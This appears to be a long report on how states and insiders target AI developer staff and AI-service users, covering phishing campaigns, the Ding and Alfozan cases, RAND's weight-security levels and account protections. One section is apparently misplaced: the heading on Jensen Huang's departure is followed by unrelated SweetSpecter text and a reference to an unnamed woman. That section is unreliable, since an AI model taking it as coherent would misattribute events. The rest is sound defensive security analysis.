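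The evidence for a link to China is thin. Cisco Talos first reported on SugarGh0st in 2023 and suggested that its operators used Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces of the language in earlier campaigns but nothing else to strengthen the attribution. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an older trojan that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use but many others can get. None of this shows who employed the attackers. OpenAI relied partly on its unnamed source, so outsiders can't assess the rest of the evidence. China routinely denies such operations.

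Proofpoint thinks the group was probably seeking non-public information about generative AI, though it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. It notes that the emails coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about American efforts to restrict China's access to the technology. The timing is weak evidence of the motive, because Proofpoint first saw the malicious files that same day and the attackers presumably prepared them earlier. The choice of targets and the request for technical staff are better evidence.

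While tracing the group's servers, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used them. Their users had asked about software flaws, subjects that would interest government employees, and attachment names that filters would not block. They had also requested variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that ChatGPT had not given the group any new capabilities. An AI developer can learn a lot about attackers who also use its product, but attackers can avoid this by using another developer's product.

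### TA419 and the false policy committee

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a group the company calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. Since at least April 2025, TA419 has tried to steal logins from people at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms, mostly in the United States and Japan, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. In 2026, the group began writing to AI policy experts.

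One email sent in February targeted an AI policy analyst at an American think tank and appeared to come from a senior Anthropic employee. Its subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". The US military's use of Claude was being publicly debated at the time, so an analyst in the field might have been pleased to be asked for an opinion.

In July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the group invited some targets to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" and asked others to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls and supply chains. The opening emails contained no links. The group sent a link only to people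 who replied, and it led to what looked like a folder of documents on OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service.

Clicking a document opened what looked like a new browser window with a Microsoft login form. The window was a picture inside the attackers' page, so its address bar could show any address they chose. The software behind it passed the victim's password and sign-in code to Microsoft within moments, selected the option to stay signed in, and copied the session cookies. Someone who had learned to check the address before typing a password could easily have checked the fake one.

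A passkey would have protected the login, because the browser checks the site's actual address and ignores a false address bar. Proofpoint recommends passkeys to organisations that TA419 might target. It also advises people to check unexpected emails with the supposed sender through another channel. That check would help even if the attacker used no fake page and simply asked for an unpublished policy paper.

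At least one target discovered the impersonation by checking with other people. Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the invitation from "Parker" felt slightly wrong and asked others in the field about it, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters article published by KSL. Parker told Reuters that she knew of one other person who had received suspicious messages in her name. Reuters does not report that the group got into anyone's account.

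Proofpoint attributes the campaign to TA419 because of its malware, its servers and its choice of targets that match Chinese intelligence priorities. The targets are the weakest evidence, since many governments would want to know Washington's plans for AI exports. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

The campaign is better evidence that states target AI policy experts than that they target AI laboratory staff. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, and those reported were experts on regulation, export controls and national strategy. It saw signs of "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone", and its analyst Mark Kelly described the new targets as an extension of the group's usual interests. The attackers used the Anthropic employee's identity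 only as a disguise, and the employee could have done little to prevent this, because impersonating someone takes only a name and a free email account.

Impersonation can still affect AI developer staff. Policy analysts talk to people at AI companies, so an attacker who gets into an analyst's account could read those conversations or continue them as the analyst.

### What CrowdStrike counted

The SweetSpecter and TA419 reports each concern a few emails. A broader June report from the security company CrowdStrike (2026) covers attacks on the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026. The company attributes more than 58% of the sector's state-sponsored targeted intrusions to groups linked to China.

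The figure does not show how often AI developers are attacked, because it is a share of the intrusions that CrowdStrike saw and could attribute, and the company's summary gives no total. The sector is also very broad. According to AsiaOne, it includes makers of computer hardware and semiconductors, IT consultants and software firms, and CrowdStrike did not identify the companies that attackers had targeted.

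CrowdStrike reasonably infers from China's wish for technological self-sufficiency that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for the country. CrowdStrike (2026) makes a stronger claim in the headline of a press release, that China "Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", but the examples in the company's summary don't support it. One group targeted email systems in Asia that might give access to government communications. Another tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations in many sectors. A third exploited software flaws at North American technology companies to stay inside their networks, but CrowdStrike does not say what the group took.

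Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters the threat extended to the leading AI laboratories and smaller developers. He has good reason to expect this, but his company also sells protection against such threats. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the report, said China fights hacking in accordance with the law, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity".

North Korea's main method is to get its people hired. A group that CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima uses false identities, some improved with AI, to get remote IT jobs. CrowdStrike says the group accounted for 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector. In these operations, a person types commands instead of leaving the work to malware. The 47% can't be added to China's 58% because the two figures measure different things. Criminals carried out 65% of all hands-on-keyboard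 operations, so Famous Chollima's share of the total was at most about a sixth.

The main purpose of these jobs is to earn salaries for the North Korean government, though AsiaOne notes that they also give it a foothold for gathering intelligence. The group has to deceive a recruiter or manager. Once hired, the worker receives a genuine account and perhaps a security key, so strong sign-in offers no protection. AI developers have expanded quickly and pay high salaries, so they are plausible employers for such a worker, but CrowdStrike does not say that any of them has hired one.

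Another North Korean group, Stardust Chollima, tampered with Axios, a free software package that programmers download about 100 million times a week. Programmers build such packages into their own products, so malicious code in one can reach companies whose staff never received a suspicious email. CrowdStrike thinks the operation probably exposed millions of users. In its account, CrowdStrike does not explain how the group gained control of Axios, whether by deceiving a volunteer or by other means, and does not name an AI developer among those affected.

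### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The case against Linwei Ding is the best evidence that an employee took AI secrets, because prosecutors proved it in court. Ding joined Google in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its supercomputing data centres. According to the indictment, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), he began uploading hundreds of company files to a personal account.

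Prosecutors later accused Ding of economic espionage as well as theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice said he had his own company and had applied to a talent programme. In the application, he wrote that the company's product would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Each count of theft carried up to 10 years in prison, and each count of economic espionage up to 15.

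Ding was convicted in January 2026. A Wall Street Journal article in Mint describes the crime as stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI and giving it to China. American law defines economic espionage as stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors don't have to show that the foreign government asked for the secrets, so a charge of economic espionage doesn't by itself mean that a spy recruited the defendant.

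Ding already had access to the information, so nobody needed to send him a fake login page. Google's sign-in system would have worked correctly every time he used it. His case also shows that an AI developer's valuable secrets include more than its models. The design of a data centre can save a competitor years of work, and the people who know it may not think of themselves as AI researchers.

States also want insiders who can see other people's data. In 2022 a court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia and sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors said he passed on private information about users who criticised the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies that run chatbots also hold private information about dissidents and journalists, so an employee who can look up accounts may interest a state that has no use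 for trade secrets.

Some Trump administration officials consider the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness and allege that some of them share secrets with Beijing, according to the Wall Street Journal. Ding is a Chinese national, but China supplies much of the world's leading AI talent, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, so we can infer almost nothing about other employees from his conviction. Nationality is a worse indicator of risk than what an employee does with company files, and relying on it would miss employees of other nationalities who sold information.

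Companies also accuse employees of taking secrets to rivals. xAI sued an engineer who had left for OpenAI, and OpenAI and Apple have been in court over similar claims. These disputes show how easily staff can take information with them, but they are not evidence of state targeting.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with illegally intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. The charge, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, does not allege espionage, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government.

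Prosecutors allege that Alfozan planted a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco around 28 September. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and drew power from a USB port on the back of a television, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. OpenAI held meetings there about technical research, product plans and commercial partnerships. Staff found the recorder two days later. The company examined it, identified Alfozan as the person it believed responsible and contacted the FBI. OpenAI dismissed him on 9 October, the day of his arrest.

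UA.News' *OpenAI engineer charged in US over listening device*, summarising an Al Jazeera report, adds that OpenAI's security staff found a second device in Alfozan's bag. Prosecutors say he had no permission to enter the room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In November prosecutors made two statements about Alfozan that seem to conflict. About a week before a bail hearing, they said they knew of no evidence that he was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. On 23 November they told the court that he had probably captured trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that they said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings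 of conversations at OpenAI. They also described a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company, and frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while the recording was going on.

Both statements can be true. Recordings may contain a trade secret without showing what their maker meant to do with it, and contact with officials of one's own country is not a crime. The prosecutors also said the recordings were made throughout September. If the hidden device was not planted until around the 28th, the earlier recordings must have come from another device or an earlier hiding place.

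Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer told the court that he has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and that he had let investigators examine his phone. The lawyer also predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would prove "illusory".

On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that his connections to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee, and a hearing followed on 3 December. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

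Public statements about the case have gone further than the charge. FBI director Kash Patel announced the arrest as a matter of protecting AI secrets and national security, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also said the case had national security implications. KQED titled its article *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Prosecutors are still investigating and could bring more serious charges, but for now the case involves an alleged secret recording and is not evidence of a state operation.

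However, securing a phone, even with Lockdown Mode, doesn't stop a recorder hidden behind a television from picking up a conversation in the same room. OpenAI apparently limited the damage by searching the room, since it found the recorder within two days of its alleged installation.

### Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia

In 2024, a suspected China-based group known as SweetSpecter sent phishing emails to the personal and corporate addresses of OpenAI employees. OpenAI's October 2024 report "Influence and Cyber Operations: An Update" says the group posed as a ChatGPT user seeking support and attached malware called SugarGh0st RAT, which would have given it control of an infected computer. According to the report, OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails before they reached employees' corporate inboxes.

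No government has publicly found that she was a spy. American officials have stressed that investigators reached no such conclusion, according to Outlook India. Singapore's government said it had never investigated her for espionage. Nvidia said it believes it lost no secrets, and China's foreign ministry called the reports groundless and defamatory.

Even if the reported contact took place, it would not show that anyone asked her for information or that she passed any on. The case is therefore not a known example of a state recruiting someone close to an AI executive. But intelligence services do sometimes approach people through their friends and partners, so companies can reasonably take the possibility seriously.

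### Copying a model without deceiving anyone

American officials also accuse Chinese organisations of distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can imitate some of the original's abilities, although the developer never sees the original's weights or source code.

In April 2026 the White House science office accused organisations in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models in secret. The accusation is not a court finding. Distillation has little to do with the targeting of staff, because anyone who can open an account can query a model through the public interface. Passkeys for employees and careful hiring would not prevent it, so a company has to look for suspicious patterns in how customers use the model.

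Reports about "AI theft" often fail to distinguish between these activities. Copying a model's answers, known as distillation, may help a rival reproduce what the model can do, but it won't reveal an unreleased product or a data centre's design. An attacker who wants those still needs an insider, a hacked account or a hidden microphone. Better protection against distillation might make employees more attractive targets if it leaves rivals with fewer other ways to get information.

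### Gaps in the public evidence

Security warnings to staff are easy to mistake for evidence of attacks. The Wall Street Journal's article opens with one of the scenarios OpenAI has presented to employees, in which a stranger befriends an OpenAI employee at a playground and turns out to be a spy. Anthropic and Google have given staff similar warnings about personal approaches. The companies' concern is understandable, but these warnings are not documented cases of targeting.

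Estimates by outside experts need similar caution. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, told the Wall Street Journal, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." An industry that has hired thousands of people so quickly probably does have undiscovered insiders. But Watt offered no data for the ratio, and it would be wrong to apply it to a case where the accused has not yet stood trial.

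Evidence about false job offers is also incomplete. Reuters could not confirm who ran the recruitment network that an analyst said was partly aimed at AI researchers. A researcher who took paid work from a firm in such a network might never realise there was anything to report.

Companies also have reasons not to disclose attacks. News of a break-in can frighten customers and investors, and publishing details may show attackers which methods the company can detect. OpenAI disclosed the SweetSpecter emails about five months after it received the tip, and could describe them as a success for its filters. A successful attack would be more embarrassing to disclose, so the known cases may make defences look better than they are.

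Neither OpenAI's account of SweetSpecter nor the published summaries from Proofpoint and CrowdStrike describe mercenary spyware on the phone of anyone who works for an AI developer. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Journalists who receive a warning often take their phones to Citizen Lab, which publishes its findings. An engineer who received the same warning would probably go to their employer's security team, which would not usually publish what it found. Similarly, the French agency ANSSI did not name the executives whose infected phones it examined.

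## Do these measures protect AI developer staff?

Most of the protections described so far come from people who had journalists, activists and officials in mind. Recommending them to AI developer staff makes sense if four things are true:

1. AI developer staff face the same attackers, who use the same methods.
2. They use the same products.
3. The protections block those methods.
4. The harm at stake is the same.

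AI developer staff fit the British definition of high risk but not the one that CISA and its partners use, which also requires little capacity for defence. This difference doesn't affect how well a protection works, since a passkey protects an engineer's account as well as it protects an exile's.

### Where the comparison holds

The groups that wrote to OpenAI's staff and to AI policy experts used much the same tricks as groups that spy on civil society. No public case involves mercenary spyware on the phone of someone at an AI developer, but other technology companies have faced spyware. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites an attack that infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company.

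The mix of methods is different, though. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on security and AI, who consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. This means getting information through people, for instance by paying, befriending or threatening them. The ranking is a judgment, not a count of attacks, but it fits the public record, in which the only person convicted of stealing an AI developer's secrets was an employee.

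Staff use the same iPhones and messaging apps as everyone else, so they benefit whenever Apple or WhatsApp fixes a flaw. But they also use internal systems that consumer settings don't cover. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters article published by NDTV, describes a July 2026 break-in by researchers from the security company Hacktron AI. The researchers said they had got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into internal systems, including the company's main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks.

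AI developer staff differ most from high-risk users such as exiles in the harm an attack can cause. When a state infects an exile's phone, the victims are the exile and the people they write to. An attacker who gets into an engineer's computer might copy a model's weights and then run the model without the developer's safeguards. The attacker might also learn what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to build. Some of these techniques can be explained in a few sentences, so an attacker could learn one by overhearing a phone call.

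Adequate protection means something different for an AI developer's staff than for an individual target such as an exile. A state has to reach a particular exile, or someone they write to, to get that exile's messages, but it can try everyone who has access to a model's weights and needs only one success. Some of those people might also help willingly, so the employer has to guard against a few of its own staff while protecting the rest, which isn't a concern for an exile securing their own devices.

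### Which measures carry over

| Measure | Does it carry over? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys and security keys | Yes | An employee who signs in normally and copies files |
| Prompt updates | Yes | Zero-days |
| Lockdown Mode and Android's Advanced Protection | Yes | A hidden recorder, or questions from a new friend |
| Checking who sent a message | Yes | A recruiter who invents a company and impersonates nobody |
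| Limiting public information | With changes | Targeting based on papers and talks |
| Securing personal accounts and devices | With changes | Private devices that staff leave unprotected |

RAND's recommendations for AI developers already include several of these measures, such as hardware security keys and, at a stricter level, installing critical updates on personal devices within two days. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest Lockdown Mode or something similar on any phone that staff use for the most sensitive research.

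Limiting public information is harder, because researchers need a public profile as much as activists do. The most useful fact for them to withhold is who can copy a model's weights. An attacker can find hundreds of employees online, but shouldn't be able to tell which 20 have that access.

Personal accounts and devices are hard to protect because an employer doesn't control them. RAND points to the theft of data from LastPass, which makes a password manager. The theft began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. A company's update rules don't cover personal computers. CISA and its partners advise organisations to warn staff that states target personal email and devices, which is sensible but leaves employees to secure them on their own.

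An AI developer can afford to do more. It could give staff security keys for their private accounts, pay for newer phones, and offer help that doesn't require staff to hand over their devices. It could also keep all work off private devices. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold model weights, though this will probably become less common. Banning such copies would protect the weights, but colleagues would still text each other from their own phones.

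These measures do little about recruitment, coercion or insiders, because in those cases the employee's account is working as intended. RAND explains that a recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state, and can invent an employer and a goal to suit the target. For example, a recruiter might pose as a campaigner for slowing AI down when approaching an employee who thinks it is advancing too fast. A state can also threaten an employee's relatives, or train someone to apply for a job at the developer.

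### How many people should have access?

Suppose each person with access to a model's weights has an independent 0.1% chance a year of being compromised by hacking, recruitment or threats. This figure is invented, because nobody has published a real one. The chance that none of *n* people is compromised in a year is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Subtracting the chance of exactly one, which is *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹, gives the chance of at least two compromises.

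| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% | 59% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Even when each person is very safe, a breach somewhere among 2,000 people is likely. This is the argument for least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their work requires. Cutting the number of people with access from 2,000 to 20 lowers the chance that at least one is compromised from 86% to 2%. To get the same result without removing anyone's access, the company would have to make each person about a hundred times safer, which no phone setting is likely to do.

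Two-person approval prevents any one person from copying the weights, so an attacker needs two compromised people. If 2,000 people have access, this lowers the risk only from 86% to 59%, because a group that large may well contain several compromised people. If 20 people have access, it lowers the risk from 2% to 0.02%. A company therefore gains most from two-person approval after it has reduced the number of people with access. The 59% figure is somewhat too high, since the two people would have to serve the same attacker at the same time and be able to approve the same request.

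The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and it makes two-person approval look better than it is. A flaw in a phone model that everyone uses could expose a whole team, and a hacker who controls one employee's account can send convincing messages to the others. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of an event that compromises all 20 people at once. The chance of at least two compromises then rises from 0.02% to about 0.12%. The two approvers should therefore differ where possible, for example by working in different teams and using different kinds of device.

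A small group may also attract more attention from attackers. If they concentrated on the 20 people and raised each person's risk to 1%, the chance of at least one compromise would be 18%, and the chance of at least two would be 1.7%. That is much worse than the figures in the table, but still far better than leaving access open to 2,000 people.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sets out five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to algorithmic insights and add more rules about how people work. The table combines examples from both reports.

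| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it means for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication and basic training |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Background checks, and no research on personal devices |
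| 4 | A typical operation by a leading state, with 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Two-person access, approval for foreign travel and a duty to report certain relationships |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Government-style clearance and no remote work on protected research |

Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. So a developer could fully meet Level 2 and still be unprepared for an employee who uploads files to a private account.

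At level 3, RAND limits access to the weights according to what people can do with them. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Restricting output lets more people work safely. In RAND's example, a server releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises a large safety margin because thieves could compress the weights or make do with part of them, but even a tenth of the model would take 28 years.

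This doesn't work for an insight that an employee can remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely instead on compartments, which divide research so that few people know all of it. They imagine a Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how it affects another team's secret training method. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader sends her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, the company also logs the transfer and looks for unusual patterns of requests. By level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the method. Each level reduces what a hacker could learn by taking over Chen's account, and what Chen could learn if she were a spy.

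Internal AI tools can undo this separation. An assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal secrets to someone who isn't allowed to open the original files, so it should have no more access than the person using it. According to a court filing described by NDTV, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of secretly recording meetings at OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty to illegal interception and denies spying.

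RAND's security levels are based on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people for the first report, and neither report tests whether a company at a given level can withstand the matching attacker. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed much more about levels 4 and 5. Some thought weights could not be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet achieve level 5. The scale is useful for finding gaps, but claiming to have reached level 3 does not prove that a developer can stop an insider.

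### What AI developers do

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone who could open its main code repository could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, that the main repository doesn't contain model weights, and that it has restricted access to sensitive research. One person said that in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security infrastructure.

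A cheaper first step for a developer is to list the company's secret data and who can reach it, as John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, recommended in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). Without such a list, a company can't apply least privilege or know which staff most need protection. Carlin had also met smaller companies that had not thought about spying at all, so an employee of an AI start-up may be closer to the American idea of low capacity than you would expect from their salary.

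OpenAI also trains its staff to expect personal approaches. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint, it tells them not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited a cleaner. It warns them about people who use sex or romance to get close to a target. In one story from the training, spies targeting an American diplomat in Russia sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a red-haired woman, and finally a young man.

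Nobody has published a test of this training, and phishing lessons elsewhere have had poor results, so there is reason for caution. Wiping a whiteboard is at least a specific action that works whether or not the employee recognises a spy. The diplomat's story may be memorable, but it could lead people to expect something more dramatic than a consultancy that offers $500 for a short report. Employees need to know whom to tell about an odd approach, and to trust that reporting it won't count against them.

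Companies can also hire people who know how states operate. At level 3, RAND calls for at least one member of the security team to have hands-on experience of state-level hacking, in attack or defence. Former intelligence officers are an obvious source of that experience, and they may notice dangers that other specialists overlook. Among the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered measures such as soundproofed rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that such measures were necessary or worth the money. The intelligence officers may be right about the threat, but after careers in secret agencies they may also be too ready to run a company the same way.

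Official advice only partly suits AI developer staff, because none of the American, British and New Zealand guides lists them among the people at risk. Carlin told Axios that regional FBI offices will brief AI developers on the insider threats each company faces. These briefings can be more specific than a public guide, but they reach employees only if the company arranges them and passes on the advice. American defence agencies have published general material on how spies recruit people and draw out information in conversation, which would be useful to a researcher going to a conference. A short public guide for AI developer staff could combine that material with the advice on passkeys, phones and private accounts.

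### Surveillance and suspicion of staff

Companies have a good reason to watch for insider threats. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking information, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports giving staff an easy way to report concerns. It is weaker evidence for constant monitoring, because the report covered only convicted employees, and many innocent employees also work odd hours, argue with managers or have money trouble.

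By level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues envisage a programme that combines data on building entry, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. It might catch people whom background checks missed, such as an employee recruited after joining, but it would also give the employer a detailed picture of people's private lives. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios that insiders are hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees".

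The files an AI developer keeps on its staff could become a target. RAND mentions a breach at the US Office of Personnel Management that affected tens of millions of records from security-clearance forms, and attributes it to a group based in China. China routinely denies such operations. If an AI developer records its employees' relationships, debts and foreign contacts, an intelligence service could use those records to recruit them. The developer should collect little of this information, delete it early and let very few people read it.

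Some measures track documents rather than staff. A company can give each recipient a slightly different copy of a secret file, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. This intrudes much less on private life than reading messages, but it works only after a leak and can't catch someone who passes on an idea from memory.

Much of the suspicion falls on foreign nationals. Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* summarises a Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of staff and applicants. One screening firm uses AI to flag people for further checks, based on data about how foreign agents target companies. A security analyst told the newspaper that ties to certain countries could be enough to make someone vulnerable to exploitation, even if they meant no harm.

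The analyst's concern is serious because a government can threaten relatives who live under its rule, but being vulnerable to that pressure doesn't make an employee guilty. If one in 1,000 employees with such ties were compromised, treating them all as suspects would be wrong in 999 cases. At ten times that rate, it would still be wrong in 99 cases out of 100. The approach would also miss people like Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, two of RAND's examples, who spied for Russia and Cuba while working inside American security agencies.

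At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive insights to people cleared by one country, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. A government might reasonably want this for a few projects. Across a whole company it would be very disruptive, since AI developers employ many foreign researchers. Access limits that apply to everyone in a role provide much of the same protection without singling anyone out. An employee whose family is under threat also needs help, and is less likely to ask for it from an employer who already treats them as a spy.

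### Open research and raising concerns

AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness, partly to attract staff and partly because it produces ideas. Compartments reduce that openness. Dr Chen may get the summary she asked for, but she won't come across the detail that would have led her to ask for something else. At level 4, staff also need a review before they publish anything that touches on sensitive research, which could delay findings that would help other developers make their models safer.

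However, a stolen insight can help a rival with every model it builds afterwards. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that strict measures were expensive but necessary against the strongest attackers. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular company. The answer should also depend on the information. A method for training much cheaper models may need to be restricted to the staff who work on it, whereas a test that reveals dangerous behaviour is often more useful if other developers can run it too.

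Secrecy can also make it harder to raise concerns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at level 2, but describe it as protection for people who report security problems. Someone worried that a model is dangerous, or that managers are misleading the public, may need to speak to a regulator or a journalist, and confidentiality agreements and monitored messages make doing so riskier. RAND accurately warns that recruiters may pose as campaigners for openness or slower progress, but a company could misuse that warning to treat every critic as a possible agent.

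According to NDTV, OpenAI employees had been warning managers about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and some concluded that their leaders cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo on the danger of Chinese infiltration, and shared it with some board members after an outsider had broken in and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only chat channels that were open to the whole company. Punishing people for going over their managers' heads would be bad for security as well as for staff, because others may then keep their warnings to themselves. Staff therefore need a confidential channel, which the security team can't monitor, to the board and to an outside authority.

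## Protecting the accounts of people who use AI services

AI developers hold their users' secrets as well as their own. A chatbot account can contain years of conversations, uploaded files and facts that the assistant has remembered about the user. Strong sign-in helps prevent a state from getting this information by taking over the account, but not from tricking the assistant into disclosing it, recruiting someone at the company, or sending the company a legal demand.

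### What an intruder gains

Suppose Ana Reyes, the imaginary sanctions researcher, uses ChatGPT to prepare for an interview with someone at an insurance company. An intruder could learn from her email when the interview is, but her ChatGPT account might also reveal the questions she plans to ask, the spreadsheet her source leaked and the parts of her argument she thinks are weak. The intruder could ask ChatGPT for a summary instead of reading it all.

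Many assistants also connect to their users' email, calendars and code. In November 2026 Anthropic began letting people link bank and investment accounts to Claude. In December OpenAI let its "dots", assistants that keep working between chats, sign in to other websites with the user's approval. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The cookie that keeps it signed in is stored in a browser on OpenAI's computers, as Notebookcheck points out. Someone who takes over the ChatGPT account may therefore be able to use those other accounts without their passwords. OpenAI requires users to carry out the most sensitive steps, such as transferring money, themselves, but an intruder might be able to do that in their place.

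| | Email account | AI account |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Messages to and from other people | Questions, drafts, uploaded files and remembered facts |
| Access to other accounts | Can reset the passwords of many | Reaches only services the user has connected |
| Impersonating the owner | Easy, from an address that contacts trust | Possible mainly through a connected account |

A high-risk user should secure their email first, and then any AI account that holds sensitive work or connects to other services. An email account usually gives an intruder more power, because it provides access to other accounts and exposes everyone who writes to the owner. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* argues that a growing number of people keep more sensitive information in ChatGPT than in their email, which is plausible for people who confide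 in a chatbot.

The attacks on AI accounts that companies have described look mostly criminal. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, reports that common malware had copied saved passwords and login cookies from people's computers, including cookies for Claude. In April 2026 Microsoft saw attackers send people at more than 2,000 organisations fake notices, supposedly from Anthropic, about broken usage rules. The notices probably led to a fake Microsoft login, which suggests that the attackers wanted work accounts more than Claude conversations.

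Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* reports that hackers used a compromised third-party AI account to enter internal systems at the software company Vercel. None of these reports attributes an attack to a state, but a state that already tries to read a dissident's email has good reason to want their AI conversations too.

### OpenAI's Advanced Account Security

OpenAI introduced Advanced Account Security, its strongest protection for ChatGPT accounts, on 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) lists journalists, elected officials, dissidents and researchers among the people the feature is for. The optional feature also covers the coding tool Codex and is available to free ChatGPT users.

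Users must register at least two passkeys or security keys, including one that works across devices. Passwords and codes sent by email or text then stop working. OpenAI also offers passkeys on ordinary accounts, but those accounts still accept a password, so an attacker can use a fake page to ask for the password instead. Axios reports that users can buy two security keys for $68, down from $126. OpenAI shows the offer to eligible users in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area. Exiles elsewhere can use a passkey for free or buy another maker's key.

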